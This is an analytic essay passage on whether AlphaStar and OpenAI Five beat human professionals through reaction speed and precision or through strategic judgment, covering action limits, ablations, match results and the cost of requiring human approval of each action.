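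Limiting the program to the screen image would not have made the contest equal either. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in matches between humans and AI, notes that a program working from pixels can still judge much more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell. It also warns that objections to other kinds of input, taken to the extreme, would prevent meaningful progress on video games until researchers had essentially solved computer vision.

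### The live loss

For the broadcast, DeepMind trained a version that could see only about one screen of the map in detail and had to spend actions moving its view. MaNa beat it by harassing its base. He loaded Immortals, heavily armoured ground units, into a flying transport called a Warp Prism and dropped them at the edge of the base. AlphaStar brought its whole army back to deal with them. MaNa picked up the Immortals, waited for the army to leave and returned.

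While AlphaStar's army went back and forth, MaNa gained time to build a stronger one. The program could have ended the raids with a Phoenix, an aircraft that can shoot down transports, but it kept building Oracles, which cannot attack aircraft. Its army was mostly Stalkers, which are mobile ranged units. The match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals.

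Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the restricted view, too little training, and a flaw that all the agents may have shared. The way this version played supports the first explanation, because it seemed worse than the earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army. It had to remember what was happening elsewhere on the map, while the earlier agents could always see it.

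DeepMind's own test suggests that the view made little difference. The company trained one new agent with the whole-map view and another with the camera view. The camera agent became almost as strong, with an estimated rating above 7,000 MMR, about the same as DeepMind's estimate for the agents that beat MaNa.

Shorter training is also a plausible cause of the loss. DeepMind had trained the camera version for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the camera version, and they lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. However, the camera version practised against a strong league from the start, so it probably learned more in seven days than the earlier agents had learned in the league's first seven days.

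The ratings also have a weakness, because they came from games between AlphaStar agents. If none of those agents raided a base the way MaNa did, an agent could reach 7,000 MMR without learning how to respond.

Korzekwa suspects that the restricted view and the shorter training mattered most, but finds it hard to dismiss a flaw shared by the different versions of AlphaStar. The case for a shared flaw looks at least as strong. The agents in the earlier games could see the whole map, and TLO said they also tended to pull back much of their army to deal with small raids. The version that later played on the public server failed to change tactics when its plan was not working. A wider view also seems unlikely to have helped much, since the program noticed the Warp Prism each time but responded badly.

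A single game cannot show how much the change in map view affected the result. DeepMind had also changed the length of training, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar.

### Good decisions that depend on speed

In game four of the secret match, AlphaStar sent a mass of Stalkers against MaNa's Immortals. Immortals normally beat Stalkers, so by human standards this was the wrong army to build. But Stalkers can "blink", or instantly jump a short distance, and a fast enough player can use this to pull each damaged one out of danger. AlphaStar attacked from several sides at once with three groups of Stalkers and gradually destroyed all the Immortals.

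Building Stalkers was a good decision for AlphaStar because it could control them so well. Irpan thinks the strategy may only work with superhuman micro, in which case a human who copied it would lose. No one can say how much of such a win came from judgment and how much from speed, because the choice was only right for a player with that speed.

MaNa credited AlphaStar's wins mostly to control. Asked whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, he said that AlphaStar won whenever the armies were similar in size, and that there had been few crucial decisions to make. His opinion deserves weight, though losing those battles may have kept him from reaching the difficult decisions.

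The matches show that AlphaStar, unlike older programs, had good enough judgment to make use of its speed, but not that it would have beaten MaNa if limited to his speed. Korzekwa leaves open whether AI can plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or whether a game that seems to require these abilities can be won at a high level without them.

AlphaStar's approach to workers may be better evidence of judgment, because it takes no special speed and so may also work for a slower player. Professionals often stop building workers at a base before it reaches its full mining capacity, because each extra worker brings in less. AlphaStar kept building them. Irpan explains that this delays the second base but leaves workers to spare if the enemy kills some. MaNa tried it in the live game and said that it had worked well, though he had practised it in only a few games and his raids probably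 did more to win that one.

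## Reaction time and teamwork in OpenAI Five

The main objection to AlphaStar, that it issued commands in fast bursts, has less force in Dota 2, where players give fewer orders. When OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it reported an average of 150 to 170 actions per minute, an ordinary rate for a human (OpenAI, 2018). The system could not exceed 450 because it acted at most once every four frames.

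Reaction time matters more because a spell's target may have only a third of a second to respond. So the dispute about OpenAI Five's mechanical advantage was mostly about how fast it reacted, how much it could see at once, and how its five heroes worked together.

### Where the delay came from

The June 2018 version reacted in about 80 milliseconds, a third of the typical human time. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) quotes the calculation by Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. The program looked at the game every fourth frame, so an event was zero to three frames old when the program saw it, or 1.5 frames on average. The program could respond on the next frame, so its average reaction time was 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds.

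OpenAI raised the program's reaction time to 200 milliseconds in July, and the final version averaged 217. Berner and colleagues explain that the delay was longer because the game sent the program its observations in bundles of four frames, then ran for another four frames while the program worked out its response. The program responded to an event in the last frame of a bundle five frames later, after 167 milliseconds, and to an event in the first frame eight frames later, after 267 milliseconds. The average is 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds.

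OpenAI used the delay to bring the program's reactions closer to human ones. The delay also saved computing power, because the game and the program could run at the same time without waiting for each other. The program could choose which of the next four frames to act on, which would have allowed very exact timing, but it never learned to use this option well. Acting on the first available frame worked better.

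When OpenAI announced that it had raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, it said it had seen no evidence of a change in how the program played, and that the program's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. But OpenAI gave no win rates to support this, and it made other large changes to the game rules at about the same time. The later paper reports ablations of the reward, the amount of training data and several other things, but not of reaction time. Games between versions with the two reaction times would have tested the claim directly.

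### Why similar averages can be unequal

The 250-millisecond figure for human reaction time comes from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues think people probably react more slowly in a Dota match. According to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), routine clicks are almost automatic, but a person may take a second or two to decide when to use an important spell. OpenAI Five's delay varied by up to 100 milliseconds, depending on where in a bundle an event fell, but it did not depend on the situation, so hard choices and ambushes took no extra time.

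In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in April 2019, someone asked OpenAI staff how OpenAI Five could counter surprise attacks so fast. A team member posting as nadipity attributed this less to reaction time than to the program never being surprised. When a human and the program raced for something both expected, such as a bonus that appears on the map at set times, the human almost always won. A more human-like limit on reaction time would have lengthened the program's delay whenever an attack was unexpected or came from out of sight.

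A player in the same discussion gave the example of Lion, a hero who can jump next to an enemy and stun them with a spell that takes 0.3 seconds to cast. The enemy can block the spell by activating an item before the cast finishes. OpenAI Five's slowest reaction was 267 milliseconds, so it could always block it in time. A person who also averaged 217 milliseconds, but with a standard deviation of 50, would be too late about 5% of the time. With an average of 250 milliseconds, they would be too late about 16% of the time, and more often if the attack came as a surprise.

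OpenAI Five also had a better view of the game than human players. At each step it received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, including each unit's health, position and distance from the program's own hero. A human has to move the camera or click on a unit to get some of this information.

In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, Fogged, who played against the program in August 2018, explained that human teams stop to wonder whether they are stronger than their opponents, while the program assessed this instantly and attacked. MoonMeander, who also played, recalled being about to kill a hero when a healing item arrived and the program used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," MoonMeander said. The program already had its 200-millisecond delay when they played.

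By the following April, Irpan (2019) thought the program now looked like a player with very good mechanics, not superhuman ones. Irpan guessed that OpenAI had put a fixed delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. Such a delay makes reactions look more human, but the program can still notice things visible for only a fraction of a second.

Berner and colleagues did not believe that differences between what the program and human players could see significantly biased the comparison. Human players could in principle get all the information the program received, and they could also see a few things it could not. In 2018, for example, the program could not at first see the areas that one hero's ability was bombarding, and it learned to walk out of them only once its health began to fall. The team did not train the program on screen images because they wanted to study strategy rather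 than vision, and because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computing required.

This shows that OpenAI Five did not see through the fog, but its view may still have given it an advantage. In a Dota fight, a human who checks one enemy's health may miss what another is doing. OpenAI's position is more convincing for slow decisions, such as which part of the map to attack next, because players have time to look up what they need. nadipity said that the team was not aiming for an exactly even contest, and pointed out that humans had advantages too, such as learning from one game to the next.

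### Five copies of one policy

A human Dota team has to talk before it can attack together. OpenAI Five's heroes could not send each other messages, yet Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the system, compared it to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

Irpan (2018) had expected the heroes to need some form of communication, but then realized why they did not. Each copy of the policy received the full state of every teammate, including position, health and which abilities were ready, so it could infer what the others were doing without communication. For example, if a teammate lost some magical energy and one of its spells became unavailable, it had just cast that spell.

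The five copies of OpenAI Five's network also had identical parameters and nearly identical observations, and they had played together for thousands of years of game time. A human player who sees an opening can't be sure that teammates have seen it too, but the copies nearly always saw the same openings and had plenty of practice in how the others would respond. In the final version, the five networks also pooled part of their processed input, so that each hero's copy could use the few observations that only another hero's copy received.

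OpenAI encouraged cooperation through a setting it called team spirit, written τ. If a hero earned a reward ρ and the team's average reward was ρ̄, the hero's copy received

*r* = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps all of it. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2, so a hero loses nothing by letting a teammate take the gold. OpenAI started training with a low τ, which made it easier for each copy to learn which of its own actions had helped, and later raised it to 1.

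The teamwork that OpenAI contrasted with reflexes is also partly a matter of speed. Five people might choose the same attack if they could pause the game and discuss it, but OpenAI Five could start it within a quarter of a second of seeing an opening. If a different person had to approve each hero's actions, the five would need to talk to one another, and OpenAI Five would lose much of this speed advantage.

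### From losing to winning

OpenAI Five played several strong teams over eight months. Berner and colleagues list the results:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05% | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese star players | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
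| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The loss on 5 August is weak evidence of how well the program plays. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience chose the program's heroes for that game and deliberately chose bad ones. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%.

The two losses later that month at The International, the game's annual championship, are more informative. Both were close, but like the older StarCraft programs, OpenAI Five lost despite its speed. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. Against paiN Gaming it killed more heroes but lost its defensive towers one after another. It also lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster that teams kill for a reward, and cast strong spells when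 few enemies were near. The Register concluded that it lacked the humans' long-term strategy.

A rule change may have contributed to the losses. Until shortly before the championship, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a creature that delivers items. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so the program could attack almost without a break. For the championship, each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill, and the program had trained under this rule for only six days. OpenAI did not think the change had caused the losses, and blamed bugs and too little training.

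OpenAI (2019) attributed the later wins to more training. By April the program had used eight times as much computing power as it had by August. The April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games, although the older version was at a disadvantage because it had trained on an earlier edition of Dota 2.

OpenAI Five's reactions did not get faster between its loss to paiN Gaming, when the delay was about 200 milliseconds, and its win over OG, when it was 217. Something else must have turned the losses into wins. Part of the improvement may still have been mechanical, since training could have made the program more precise in fights as well as better at strategy. The comparison also doesn't show whether the program would have beaten OG if it had reacted to surprises as slowly as a human. No similar comparison is available for AlphaStar's first matches.

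OG was the reigning world champion, but Irpan notes that one ranking placed it only eleventh at the time of the match. He did not think this mattered much, because the program had already beaten other professional teams. N0tail, one of OG's players, raised a more serious doubt. He expected to win at least one game in five and to win very reliably after fifty. He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

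### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play online against OpenAI Five or alongside it, which gave the public a chance to find such flaws. In the competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. The program won 7,215 of them (99.4%) and lost 42.

That figure includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. OpenAI counted them all as wins. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Excluding them may be slightly unfair to the program, because most people who abandoned a game were probably losing, but it hardly changes the result.

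The 42 losses were spread unevenly among the 29 teams that won at least once. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams had winning streaks of between three and ten games. OpenAI had switched off learning, so a team that found a successful approach could repeat it against the same opponent. This supports N0tail's view that people could learn to exploit the program's weaknesses. Few teams did so in four days, but most of the teams that played were not professional, and OG never got to play its fifty games.

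### What the program did not have to do

These matches used a simpler version of Dota 2 than the one professionals play. Teams choose heroes that work well together and against the enemy's heroes, so the number of possible teams matters more than the number of heroes. The 17 heroes that OpenAI Five supported can form 6,188 teams of five, while the full 117 can form about 168 million.

OpenAI tried to add more heroes. After several weeks of training with up to 25, the program played the new ones about as well as the top 5% of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. However, early progress may be a poor guide to how long it takes to reach the top, which the experience with 25 heroes suggests was the harder stage.

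The rules also excluded four items and bonuses that let a player control several units at once, including some that create illusions, or false copies of a hero. Berner and colleagues say this avoided extra technical work. The players in the August match had heard instead that the ban was there because the program might control several units more perfectly than any human could. Merlini, one of those players, thought the ban also helped the program, because it never had to work out which hero was real.

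People wrote fixed rules that determined which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought, which items they kept ready for use, which abilities they improved and where the courier went. Humans had therefore made some of the program's slower strategic decisions before the match, so the program spent no time on them during play.

### Evidence of planning

Reflexes alone probably don't explain OpenAI Five's wins. Last-hitting, or striking the final blow on a creep to earn its gold, rewards exact timing. Blitz judged the June 2018 version to be about as good at this as the median Dota player, even though it reacted in 80 milliseconds. Yet the same version won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team from the top 1%. It often gave up the part of the map that was easiest for it to defend in order to take the enemy's, a strategy that professionals had adopted only in the previous few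 years.

Berner and colleagues also tested how far ahead the program's training should look. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With one step every *T* = 0.133 seconds, the program's time horizon is

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

With a horizon of *H* seconds, a reward *t* seconds away counts for about e^(−*t*/*H*) of its full value. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% with a three-minute horizon and about 43% with a twelve-minute horizon.

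OpenAI took a skilled version of OpenAI Five trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave better results, up to the longest tested, which were between six and twelve minutes, but the gains shrank. Because all the versions had the same reaction delay, the improvement must have come from actions that pay off minutes later rather than from faster reactions.

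Other evidence also suggests that very long horizons were unnecessary. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new program from scratch, called Rerun, which beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Rerun's horizon never exceeded six minutes, while OpenAI Five's had reached fourteen.

A program can learn from distant rewards without planning, by acquiring habits that help later without representing any particular goal. To look for goals, the team trained small additional networks to predict, from the policy's internal state, which enemy buildings each hero would help to destroy. Jonathan Raiman, a member of the team, said that the heroes appeared to commit to particular targets 60 to 90 seconds ahead. In one case, the enemy chased away two heroes who were heading for a tower, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it fell. This looks like a plan that changed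 with the circumstances, although a good spectator might have predicted the same thing from watching the game.

A human supervisor could not have approved OpenAI Five's strategy in advance without a better way of reading it. The program produced only its next action, and people needed additional networks to get even a rough idea of what it would do later.

OpenAI Five also had clear weaknesses in planning. It was poor at placing wards, items that reveal part of the map, and sometimes dropped several in the same spot. One Reddit user thought it reacted to what it saw but failed to anticipate enemies who were out of sight. N0tail's complaint about vision is consistent with this.

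### Programs with human-like delays

Experiments in other games come closer to showing what a program can do without faster reactions. DeepMind trained programs to play Capture the Flag, a team game based on the first-person shooter *Quake III*. Each program saw only the screen image from its own character's position, with no overview of the map. DeepMind then trained a version with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21% of their games against it. This is good evidence that the program did not need faster reactions to win, although the delay did not limit how accurately it aimed.

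Firoiu and colleagues tested a somewhat shorter delay in *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, and it hurt performance much more. A fighting game depends heavily on split-second responses, while a team carrying a flag across a map can make up for slow reactions with good positioning. Dota 2 has both kinds of situations, so neither result shows how OpenAI Five would have done with a longer delay.

These delays are also much shorter than the second or more that a person would need to approve an action. No published match shows how well OpenAI Five would have played with a delay that long.

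### After OpenAI Five

OpenAI retired the program from competition in April 2019. Dota 2 changes often, and each update would have required more training. The evidence from its matches is now more than seven years old and comes from a program that learned one game by playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of it.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match with much stricter conditions than OpenAI Five's. Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at *League of Legends*, a close relative of Dota 2, in 2026. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that the model would watch the screen through a camera, with its reaction time and click rate limited to human levels. Musk also wanted it to learn the game by reading and experimenting. Faker, the star of the leading team T1, told reporters that December that he expected to win, according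 to Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI in 2026*.

The camera would remove the direct access to game data that players objected to in OpenAI Five. A cap on reaction time would not necessarily make the model react more slowly to unexpected events.

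## How much of AlphaStar's strength depended on speed

After complaints about AlphaStar's first matches, DeepMind tightened the limits on the program and tested it on Blizzard's public server in the summer of 2019. It also trained other agents under stricter and looser limits and compared their strength. This comparison is more direct evidence of how much speed mattered than the matches against TLO and MaNa.

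### The limits of the 2019 version

The new version could carry out at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. The January limits had allowed 50. Oriol Vinyals says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that DeepMind also limited actions over longer periods to keep the average rate reasonable.

Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but DeepMind and the game count actions differently. DeepMind counted selecting units, giving them an order and choosing a target as one action, which the game can count as up to three. AlphaStar could therefore stay within the limit and still register well over 264 APM on the game's counter. However, each camera movement now counted as one of the 22 actions.

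AlphaStar could still act in bursts by using all 22 actions in about one second and then waiting four seconds, but its largest possible burst was less than half as large as before.

Vinyals and colleagues report the same two sources of delay as in the first matches. Processing took about 110 milliseconds, and the wait AlphaStar set before its next look at the game averaged 370 milliseconds, up from 250. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event at a random moment would go unseen for 185 milliseconds on average, and AlphaStar would respond about 295 milliseconds after the event. Uneven waits make the average response time longer, because an event is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one.

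That is slower than a typical human, but AlphaStar could choose shorter waits in a battle. Vinyals and colleagues give no separate figure for combat.

AlphaStar also had to use a camera. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it received little more than their owner and position, which is roughly what a person can read from the minimap. Invisible units such as Dark Templar appeared in its data only when they were on camera.

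### AlphaStar's speed and its opponents' speed

Vinyals and colleagues compared the final agents with human players on the public server, using effective actions per minute (EPM):

| Race | AlphaStar's average EPM | Human average EPM | AlphaStar's peak EPM | Human peak EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

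AlphaStar averaged 3% to 13% more effective actions per minute than the human players, and its peaks were lower. The humans averaged more total actions per minute (APM), but about two thirds of their actions were effective, compared with 81% of AlphaStar's when it played Zerg and just over 90% when it played the other races.

Peak actions per minute are a poor measure of skill in combat. The highest human figures probably come from holding down keys, and the comparison between AlphaStar and human players does not separate combat from the rest of the game.

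Korzekwa's replay analysis is a better check. Professionals in that sample usually gave 17 to 29 commands in their busiest five seconds of combat, so AlphaStar's limit of 22 is in the middle of the human range. This comparison somewhat understates AlphaStar's speed, because a person may need a separate click to select units that AlphaStar selected as part of the same action.

### What the professional approved

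TLO, the professional player who approved the camera interface and the limits on AlphaStar's speed, had joined the team by 2019 and was one of the paper's authors. He said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He also found that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once.

TLO knew the program well, but he was not independent, and he was describing how the games felt to him. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players on the server who watched replays from AlphaStar's anonymous accounts noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human.

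AlphaStar still had several advantages in precision. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to rely on groups they set up in advance. It could target places outside the camera's view more accurately than a person clicking on the minimap. It also received exact data that people have to remember or work out, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until a unit can attack again.

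Within the camera's view, AlphaStar aimed less precisely than a human, because it chose targets from a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map. Vinyals put its precision at about half the width of a medium-sized unit. The paper adds that because AlphaStar had learned from human games, it did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, but cites only TLO's statement in support.

### Results on the public server

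Each of the three final agents played 30 games on the European server:

| Race | Rating (MMR) | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. The version trained only to imitate humans averaged 3,699, more than 2,300 points lower. Acting at a human-like rate was therefore far from enough to reach Grandmaster level, although further training may have improved AlphaStar's control of its units as well as its strategy.

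The stricter limits are only one possible reason that the later Protoss agent was rated lower than the agents that beat MaNa. DeepMind's January estimate put those earlier agents at about 7,000 MMR, while the later agent was rated 6,196 against Protoss opponents. But the January estimate came from games between AlphaStar agents on a single map, and the later agent also had to play against all three races on four maps.

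The opponents had agreed to possibly play AlphaStar but did not know which games were against it. Players noticed that three AlphaStar accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, so DeepMind had to cut one stage of the test short and spread later games over more accounts.

Keeping AlphaStar's identity secret made the ratings more representative of ordinary play, but it also protected AlphaStar from players who might have looked for its weaknesses over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how it would perform against such players. Dave Churchill, a researcher on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and was not close to world-champion level.

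### Changing the action limit

For the ablation, DeepMind trained a separate agent under each of several action limits. All the agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map. DeepMind estimated each agent's Elo rating from about 11,000 games against a fixed set of test programs. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "elite" opponent is rated 603.

An agent rated *d* points below its opponent has an expected score, or average share of points with a draw counting as half, of

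*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The last column below applies this formula to a match against the agent with the standard limit.

| Action limit | Most actions per minute | Elo | Expected score against the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 30% |

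The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of the usual 10, which would give 27% and 42% for the two slowest agents. Using 10 fits the paper's other results better. It gives the imitation-trained agent, rated 936, an 87% win rate against the elite opponent, the same rate the paper reports.

Halving the limit made no measurable difference to the rating. The gap was four points, and chance alone could move a rating by several points over 11,000 games. Cutting the limit to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 395.

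Halving the limit may have done so little partly because AlphaStar rarely used its full allowance. If it looked at the game every 370 milliseconds and acted each time, it would make about 160 actions a minute, well below the limit of 264. Good human players also act less often than the limit allows. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) used recorded games by the top 22% of players. An average game lasted about 11 minutes, or 15,000 game updates, and players acted on roughly one update in twelve. That is about 110 actions a minute, or 42% of AlphaStar's limit.

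Some changes to AlphaStar's training affected its rating more than a large cut in speed did. An agent trained at the standard action limit but without rewards for following human strategies reached a rating of 1,400, slightly below the agent at a quarter of the limit. An agent trained without any human data reached only 149. Expanding the training league with agents that specialised in finding weaknesses raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a larger gain than raising the action limit from 25% to 100% of the standard.

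Even the slowest agent was fairly strong. It could act only about once every 2.3 seconds on average, but its rating implies that it would win about 77% of games against the imitation-trained agent playing at the standard action limit. The imitation-trained version on the public server outranked 84% of human players. A slow program can still accomplish a lot with each action because one order can move an entire army.

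An earlier experiment also suggests that a program can beat a human without acting quickly. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019), a program that made one decision every two seconds beat a player from the Gold league, the third lowest of seven, by four games to one. However, each decision could trigger several commands, and the human had agreed not to use certain blocking tactics that the program had never faced.

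### Why more speed made the agents weaker

Agents with a higher limit on their action rate, or none, did worse than the standard agent. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent more of their training refining micro and less learning varied strategies. If a fast attack wins most of an agent's practice games, training does little to push it toward other strategies.

TLO saw something similar during development. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind restricted its speed, AlphaStar's play had been "a little bit degenerate", often favouring a single type of unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. Its strategies became more varied soon after the restriction. The mass of Stalkers that beat MaNa also fits his description.

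The explanation is plausible, but the ablation does not test it directly. The differences of 129 and 148 points are too large to come from luck in the test games, though they could come partly from luck in training, since two agents trained the same way may learn different strategies. Rating several agents trained under each limit would show how large that effect is.

The fast agents were weaker because of what they had learned by the time DeepMind tested them, not because speed is harmful in itself. A program without a speed limit can also act slowly, so the best possible program without a limit must be at least as good as the best one with a limit. With longer training, the fast agents might have overtaken the limited ones.

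### What the ablation says about approval

In the earlier example, where a person spends one second approving each action, the program could take 49 actions a minute. That is 19% of AlphaStar's limit and falls between the rates of the two slowest agents in the ablation. Interpolating between their ratings gives a rating of about 1,300 to 1,330 and an expected score of 20% to 23% against an agent that does not wait for approval. If each approval covered ten actions, the program could take 183 a minute, and the ablation suggests that the lower rate would barely weaken it.

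These estimates don't account for the delay that human supervision would add. Every agent in the ablation could respond as soon as it observed the game, provided it hadn't reached its action limit. The 110 milliseconds of processing time occurred in live games but not in training. A human-supervised program would act a second late as well as less often, so it would probably score lower than these estimates.

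The supervised program would also have to space its actions evenly, because it waits a second for each approval. An agent at 19% of the limit could make about four actions in five seconds, all of them at the decisive moment.

Because DeepMind trained each agent under its own limit, the slow ones could learn strategies that need few actions. The ablation is therefore a reasonable guide to programs designed for supervision from the start, but it probably underestimates how much a fast program would lose if it were later made to wait for a human. DeepMind ran one test without retraining, in which it changed the limit on the imitation-trained agent, had it play against itself, and found that the standard limit did not weaken it. But that agent had learned its pace from humans, so it may have had less use for extra speed than the final AlphaStar.

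The agents in the ablation also trained only briefly, on at most 10 billion steps each, which is about two days of the full version's 44. Weaker agents may depend on speed more or less than stronger ones do.

The test opponents were all programs, and extra speed might help more against humans, who are easier to overwhelm with attacks in several places at once. Playing other races or maps might also require more actions. DeepMind varied how often the agents could act but not how precisely they aimed, so a slow agent kept much of the mechanical advantage that critics had complained about.

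### The effect of the camera

DeepMind tested the camera separately, using agents that had only imitated humans. The agent beat the elite opponent in 96% of games with a view of the whole map and 87% with the camera, so it lost about three times as often with the camera.

The difference is about 220 Elo points, more than the loss from cutting the action limit to a quarter. The two figures come from different kinds of agents and opponents, so they only suggest that the camera view mattered at least as much as a moderate change in speed. In January's comparison, where the agents also learned from practice games, the camera made little difference. Practice may teach an agent to move its camera well, which would explain why the camera weakened the imitation-trained agent more.

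### Later learning agents

Other teams built on AlphaStar's methods with much less computing power. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that played only Terran and, like the first AlphaStar, was not restricted to a camera view. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each.

SCC had no fixed action limit. Its average rate rose from 250 to about 400 APM as it learned from practice games, with peaks below 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top human players, but Huang, Wu and colleagues write in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that it far exceeds human rates. Both descriptions may be fair, since SCC's average was close to MaNa's but SCC may have wasted fewer actions.

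The two professionals were impressed by SCC's economy, constant expansion and harassment of their bases. They did not attribute their losses to its speed, and thought its unit control could still improve. SCC also won a game with large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and some players then adopted this strategy. The Viking strategy is better evidence of good decisions than the Stalker attack against MaNa, because people could copy it.

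Tencent's TStarBot-X was slower than AlphaStar. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program averaged 196 EPM and peaked at 519, compared with 211 and 823 for AlphaStar playing the same race, Zerg. TStarBot-X won all 24 games against two Master league players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. However, it could see the whole map, and its developers used hand-written rules to help it learn which units counter which. The results show that a program can beat very good players without high peak speeds, but not that it can do so with a human's limited view of the map.

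Huang and colleagues tested whether players could learn to exploit a program over repeated games, which DeepMind's anonymous games could not measure. Their program, ROA-Star, played 20 games against each of three Protoss professionals, who could try whatever they liked to find its flaws. It won 12 against Cyan and 10 each against Jieshi and MacSed. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the players learned how it played. A program does not slow down over 20 games, so the decline must come from its decisions becoming easier to predict or exploit.

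They also point out that Grandmasters had easily beaten AlphaStar on the public server with unusual strategies such as the "cannon rush", in which a player builds armed towers close to the enemy's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely sent scouts and often failed to detect its opponent's plans. When Huang and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaStar to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded it for useful scouting, its win rate against one Stalker strategy rose from 22% to 52%.

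Mathieu and colleagues trained agents only on recorded human games. Their best agents won 90% of games against an earlier version of AlphaStar that DeepMind had trained to imitate human players. Because the agents could not discover new tactics by playing, they had little opportunity to develop the superhuman micro that TLO saw in early versions of AlphaStar.

Some recent work has made StarCraft II experiments smaller or slower. *Two-Bridge* (2026) provides maps for studying strategy without training a program for the full game. According to *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), the TextStarCraft II interface tests language models on high-level strategy without requiring them to control each unit.

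## Humans with AI tools against autonomous players

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat professionals who played without AI help. Measuring the penalty of human supervision would require comparing a program acting alone with a person using the same program. No published experiment in StarCraft II or Dota 2 seems to have made this comparison with a program that strong. The closest evidence comes from mixed human-AI teams in similar games, from chess, and from experiments on people working with AI at other tasks.

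### The missing comparison

A good experiment would enter one program against one set of opponents and vary only the human's part. The program would play under four conditions:

- freely, with nobody watching
- with a fixed delay before each action, which software then approves automatically
- with the same delay, during which a person may reject the action
- freely, while a person may change its plan

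Automatic approval may look pointless, but it separates the cost of being slow from the effect of human judgment. If *R* is the program's rating under each condition, then

loss from waiting = *R*(free) − *R*(automatic approval)

gain from judgment = *R*(human approval) − *R*(automatic approval)

Requiring human approval of an AI's actions improves the chance of winning only if the benefit of the person's judgment outweighs the harm from the delay. That judgment can also make play worse, because a person may reject good actions.

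Based on DeepMind's ablation, having a person take one second to approve every action would lower an AlphaStar agent's rating by at least 210 Elo points, and by more if the delay to each action is also counted. The person's vetoes would have to improve the agent's play enough to make up for that loss, but nobody has measured how much they would help.

### Playing alongside OpenAI Five

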